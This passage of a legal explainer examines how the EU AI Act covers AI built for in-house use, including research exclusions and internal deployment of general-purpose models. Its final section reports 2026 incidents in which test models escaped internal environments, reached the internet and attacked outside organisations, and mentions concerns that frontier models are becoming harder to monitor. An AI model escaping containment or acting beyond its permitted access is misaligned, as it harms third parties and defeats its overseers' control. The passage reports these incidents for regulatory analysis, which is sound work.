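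This exemption doesn't mention the AI Act, but it may affect classification. Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a device high-risk only if the law requires a third-party conformity assessment for it, and Article 5(5) of the medical-device law removes that requirement. On this reading, the hospital's tool is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act fits this reading because it requires providers to follow the medical-device law's conformity assessment procedure, and that law requires no such procedure for an exempt device.

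The hospital has the better argument on the wording. The contrary argument is that the type of device should decide, since a missed tumour is just as dangerous whoever wrote the software. A recital of the EU's 2026 amendment gives this some support, stating that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer lawfully chooses a procedure without a notified body. But that recital concerns a choice between procedures, and the hospital has no procedure to follow. It would still be unwise for the hospital to rely on its argument without checking the joint guidance on the two laws that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued in 2025.

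The argument also holds only while the exemption applies. If the hospital gives the software to a partner hospital that is a separate legal entity, the exemption no longer covers it, and the software probably becomes high-risk. Even then, the full list of duties may not apply. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, the Commission must adopt delegated acts under the new Article 2(13) that specify which requirements can be limited for regulated products. The acts are due by 2 August 2027 and can limit only requirements for which the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection.

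A different tool in the same hospital could still be high-risk. Annex III lists emergency patient triage systems, so software that decides who is seen first in the emergency department falls under Article 6(2), which applies whether or not a notified body must assess the system.

### What applies already

The Article 5 bans already apply to all of these organisations. The most relevant one for employers is the ban on using biometric data to infer emotions at work. The European Commission counts facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. An in-house tool that scores employees' enthusiasm from their faces on video calls is therefore illegal now, however well it is documented. A tool that assesses the tone of a cover letter is outside this ban but may still be high-risk because it evaluates candidates. Emotion recognition for medical or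 safety reasons is lawful at work, though generally high-risk.

A newer ban, in force since 2 December 2026, could affect companies that build image generators for their own marketing teams. A provider may not put a generator into service if it is intended to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a generator that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that adapts an open-weight image model for internal use should therefore check that the model's safeguards work, even if no employee has misused it.

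*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Cobalt, stresses that the transparency duties in Article 50 also apply already. They don't cover the CV tool if it only ranks documents. If the employer adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, the employer must make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

### Systems already in service

Article 111(2) exempts the CV tool from the high-risk duties if it goes into service before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards. The employer is exempt from these duties as both provider and deployer, because the Act's term "operators" includes both.

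According to the 2026 amendment, the date of the first unit counts for every later unit of the same type and model. An employer that starts using the tool in its Dublin office in 2027 could therefore install the same version in its Lyon office in 2028 without new obligations. But the first unit must have gone into service lawfully, and it isn't clear whether a breach of another law, such as the GDPR, would disqualify it.

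It is also unclear what counts as a significant change. Adding video analysis surely counts and fixing a bug surely doesn't, but regular retraining on new hiring data is harder to classify. An employer that built its tool on a licensed language model may also have to switch models when the developer retires the old one, and the replacement may rank people quite differently. The safest course is to keep a dated record of the version in use before December 2027 and of every later change.

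### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For a banned practice, the limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the provider's or deployer's main duties, or of Article 50, the limit is €15 million or 3%. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For SMEs, the lower of the two figures applies in each case.

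These limits depend on the whole company's turnover, even if the in-house tool earns nothing. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for neglecting its provider duties. For an SME with a turnover of €20 million, the limit would be €600,000. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a city council and a private company with the same CV tool may face different penalties.

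## Where the claim is partly right: research and general-purpose models

An organisation that keeps its AI in-house has a serious argument that the Act does not apply if it is doing research or has trained a general-purpose model that never leaves the company. Both arguments cover fewer cases than they first appear to. The second is also disputed, and in late 2026 the European Commission was questioning two leading AI developers about models that had broken out of internal tests.

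### The two research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, including their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which an organisation built them and put them into service. The exclusion can last for as long as a system runs, provided nobody uses it for anything else.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion applies even if the work isn't scientific or the organisation plans to sell the result. Pistillo (2025) points out in the Apollo Research memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that Article 2(8) is about research that produces an AI system, while Article 2(6) can cover an AI system that does research.

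Suppose a university builds a system that marks essays, to study whether software marks some groups of students more harshly than human examiners do. While the researchers run it on old essays, Article 2(6) exempts it. In 2028 the department uses the system to mark that year's exams. Research is then no longer the sole purpose, so Article 2(6) stops applying. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt the system either, because the university has put it into service for its own use. Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed high-risk use, so the university has a provider's duties, even if the researchers are still collecting data or everyone calls the system a prototype.

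A system built for ordinary business isn't excluded from the Act when scientists use it for research, because Article 2(6) requires research to be the purpose of both development and use. Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems used in research remain under the Act. Recital 109 is looser and seems to exempt anyone who develops *or* uses a general-purpose model for scientific research from the duties on models. Pistillo rejects that reading because, under Court of Justice case law, a recital cannot override an article.

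Commercial research is harder to classify. Suppose a perfume company builds a system that reads volunteers' faces to find out which scents they enjoy. Emotion recognition is generally high-risk, so the company would benefit from the exclusion, but the Act doesn't define scientific research. Under the GDPR's recitals, the term is broad and includes applied and privately funded research, which favours the company. Pistillo relies mainly on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale research under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product or process. He derives two tests from this, scale and purpose. The perfume study is small and controlled, but its purpose is to sell perfume, so it probably wouldn't qualify for the exclusion.

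The comparison with REACH is open to doubt. REACH measures scale in tonnes per year, which has no counterpart in software, and Pistillo concedes that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as at the Large Hadron Collider. His use of recital 25 is also questionable. The recital mentions product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models", which most naturally means work on an AI product, and the company's product is perfume. Even so, "sole purpose" is a strict condition, and a company that feeds the results straight into its sales decisions would be taking a risk by relying on the research exemption.

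The research exclusion makes little difference for many research tools. Software that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein, for example, serves no use listed in Annex III, so a drug company would normally have very few obligations for it even without the exclusion.

The European Commission has promised guidance on the two exclusions, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Its answers to common questions add little to the text of Article 2(6).

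### Why models differ from systems

The words "own use" bring in-house AI systems under the Act, but they have no equivalent for general-purpose models, because Article 2(1)(a) covers those models only when a provider places them on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market.

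Few in-house builders become providers of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the market is not the model's provider.

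An employer that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^23, far more than an employer would need to adapt the model to read CVs.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

Recital 97 is the most helpful text for an organisation that trains its own general-purpose model. Under it, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

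A bank that trains a model and uses it only to summarise minutes of internal meetings meets both conditions. If the model also writes the bank's helpline answers to customers, the process may well be essential to a service. If it ranks job applicants, it affects their rights, and the bank would have to meet the duties on models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, as well as those for a high-risk system.

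The European Commission states the same conditions in reverse. It considers internal use of a general-purpose model to be placing on the market "at least if" the use is essential for a product or service to third parties on the Union market, or affects the rights of people in the Union. For more examples, it refers to section 3.1.2 of its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which Pistillo quotes as listing a model "used for internal processes". Since the Commission's answers cite that section alongside the two conditions, the example probably doesn't cover every internal process.

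The guidelines are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The words "at least" allow the Commission to count other internal uses later. The bank's meeting summaries are still fairly safe, because recital 97 says the duties should "in any case" not apply to such uses.

Under Recital 97, the most powerful general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A leading AI developer therefore can't avoid the obligations simply by calling its use of such a model an internal process. But the recital doesn't specify whether the developer must first have placed the model on the market, which is the point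 in dispute.

### Four routes to covering internal deployment

AI developers often use a model themselves before anyone else can, and may never release it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo's memorandum, published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, sets out four ways the Act might cover this practice, known as internal deployment.

| Provision | How it could cover internal deployment | Main limit |
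|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), putting into service | The developer supplies a system for its own use in the Union | Applies to systems only |
| Article 2(1)(a), placing on the market | Use in the developer's own business counts as commercial activity | Strains the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| Article 2(1)(b), deployers in the Union | Staff in an EU office use an internal coding agent | Brings only a deployer's duties |
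| Article 2(1)(c), output used in the Union | A developer abroad sends an internal system's research results to its EU staff | Depends on where staff use the output |

All four routes start from AI systems, which limits what they achieve. An internal coding agent serves no use listed in Annex III, so its developer would have few duties for it as a system. The duties that matter for a dangerous model are in Article 55, which applies to models rather than systems. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

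The most important of the three objections Pistillo tests is that Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only once a developer places them on the market. Two of his three replies are that "placing on the market" can include use inside the developer's own business, and that it would be perverse for the Act to cover internal systems built on weaker models but leave out the most capable models.

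His best reply is based on recital 97, which says that a model should be considered placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do little until its developer gives it an interface, tools and access to other software, which make it part of a system. On this argument, most useful internal deployment brings the model under the Act.

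The wording of recital 97 supports Pistillo, because it mentions putting into service, and that term includes own use. But he also argues that recital 109 can't override an article, and a developer could say the same about recital 97. He would presumably answer that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, which a recital may do. Location could also matter, because if only staff in California use the system, it is hard to say that the developer has put it into service in the Union.

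The other two objections rely on the research exclusions, and Pistillo thinks each exclusion exempts only part of internal deployment. Under Article 2(6), he would exempt models that researchers train with a deliberate fault, such as a hidden objective, to study how the fault behaves. He would also exempt models built for research into the inner workings of neural networks. He would not exempt a system that improves the efficiency of the company's chips or fixes weaknesses in the company's current products. He accepts that the line is blurred, since a discovery made in pure research may end up in the next commercial model.

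He reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before internal deployment. He leaves open whether it excludes all work in that period from the Act, including the main training run.

Pistillo finds that the provisions can be read consistently, with internal deployment generally covered and scientific research exempt, but he still calls the matter an open question. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short summary of the memorandum, says that internal models and systems are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act.

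### The case against a broad reading of "placing on the market"

Pistillo bases his broad reading on two other texts. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation defines it to include use in a trader's own business. If the term has the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it gives the model to its own engineers.

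There is a strong case against the broad reading. The legislators had a term that covers own use, "putting into service", and in Article 2(1)(a) they applied it to systems but not to models. The broad reading would give models almost the same coverage anyway. Pistillo concedes that the two terms would then differ only for uses outside business, and that the reading may fail for this reason. The definitions also differ in that one refers to use "in the Union" and the other to use "on the Union market".

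The deforestation regulation can equally be cited against the broad reading, because its definition explicitly includes a company's use in its own business and the AI Act's does not. Recital 97's test of whether an internal process is essential to third parties would also have little point if every business use already counted. The EU left the definition of placing on the market unchanged when it amended Article 3 in 2026. The broad reading is probably wrong, but the argument from integration into a system doesn't depend on it.

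California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, whether or not a model has reached a market. This gives only limited support to a developer who argues that the EU would have mentioned internal use explicitly if it had wanted to regulate it. California acted after the EU had finished its law, and recital 97 shows that the EU's legislators did consider internal processes. The Californian law is also much narrower in other respects, and it does not cover an employer's use of a CV tool.

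### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an in-house environment for testing their cybersecurity skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and Google later reported a similar incident with Gemini. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. She warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house.

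The Commission's clearest statement on timing came in September, when it told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its large pre-training run. This fits Article 55, which includes risks from a model's development. But a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market, so the statement covers the early life of a model that the company releases and doesn't settle what happens if the company never releases it.

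The European Commission narrows that gap by treating every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. An internal version of a released model therefore counts as already on the market, even if no outsider has used it. If OpenAI's research model shares a pre-training run with a released one, the Commission could apply the rules to it without deciding whether they cover unreleased models.

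Lawyers disagree about how the Act applies to the incidents. In Soares's article, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel says there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing, and describes the Act as product legislation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but think future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers say the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

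The lawyers who rely on the exemption have a good argument if the model had never been on the market, because Article 2(8) expressly mentions testing. Their argument is much weaker if the model was a version of one already released. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase fits an escape badly, since nobody planned to run the test outside the laboratory.

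The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

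The Commission may need answers to these questions to work out whether the Act applies, so asking them doesn't reveal its view on scope. Its reported reaction to an earlier incident is slightly better evidence. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. This suggests the Commission considers at least some testing incidents reportable, though that may be because the models involved were already on the market.

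The Commission might also be able to avoid the question of scope by using the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which both companies have signed. Signatories commit to reassessing risks after serious incidents, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping these commitments.

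The Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, for which the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. If it brings a case for failed risk assessment, it will have to explain why Article 2(8) doesn't exclude the tests, and the companies could challenge that explanation in court.
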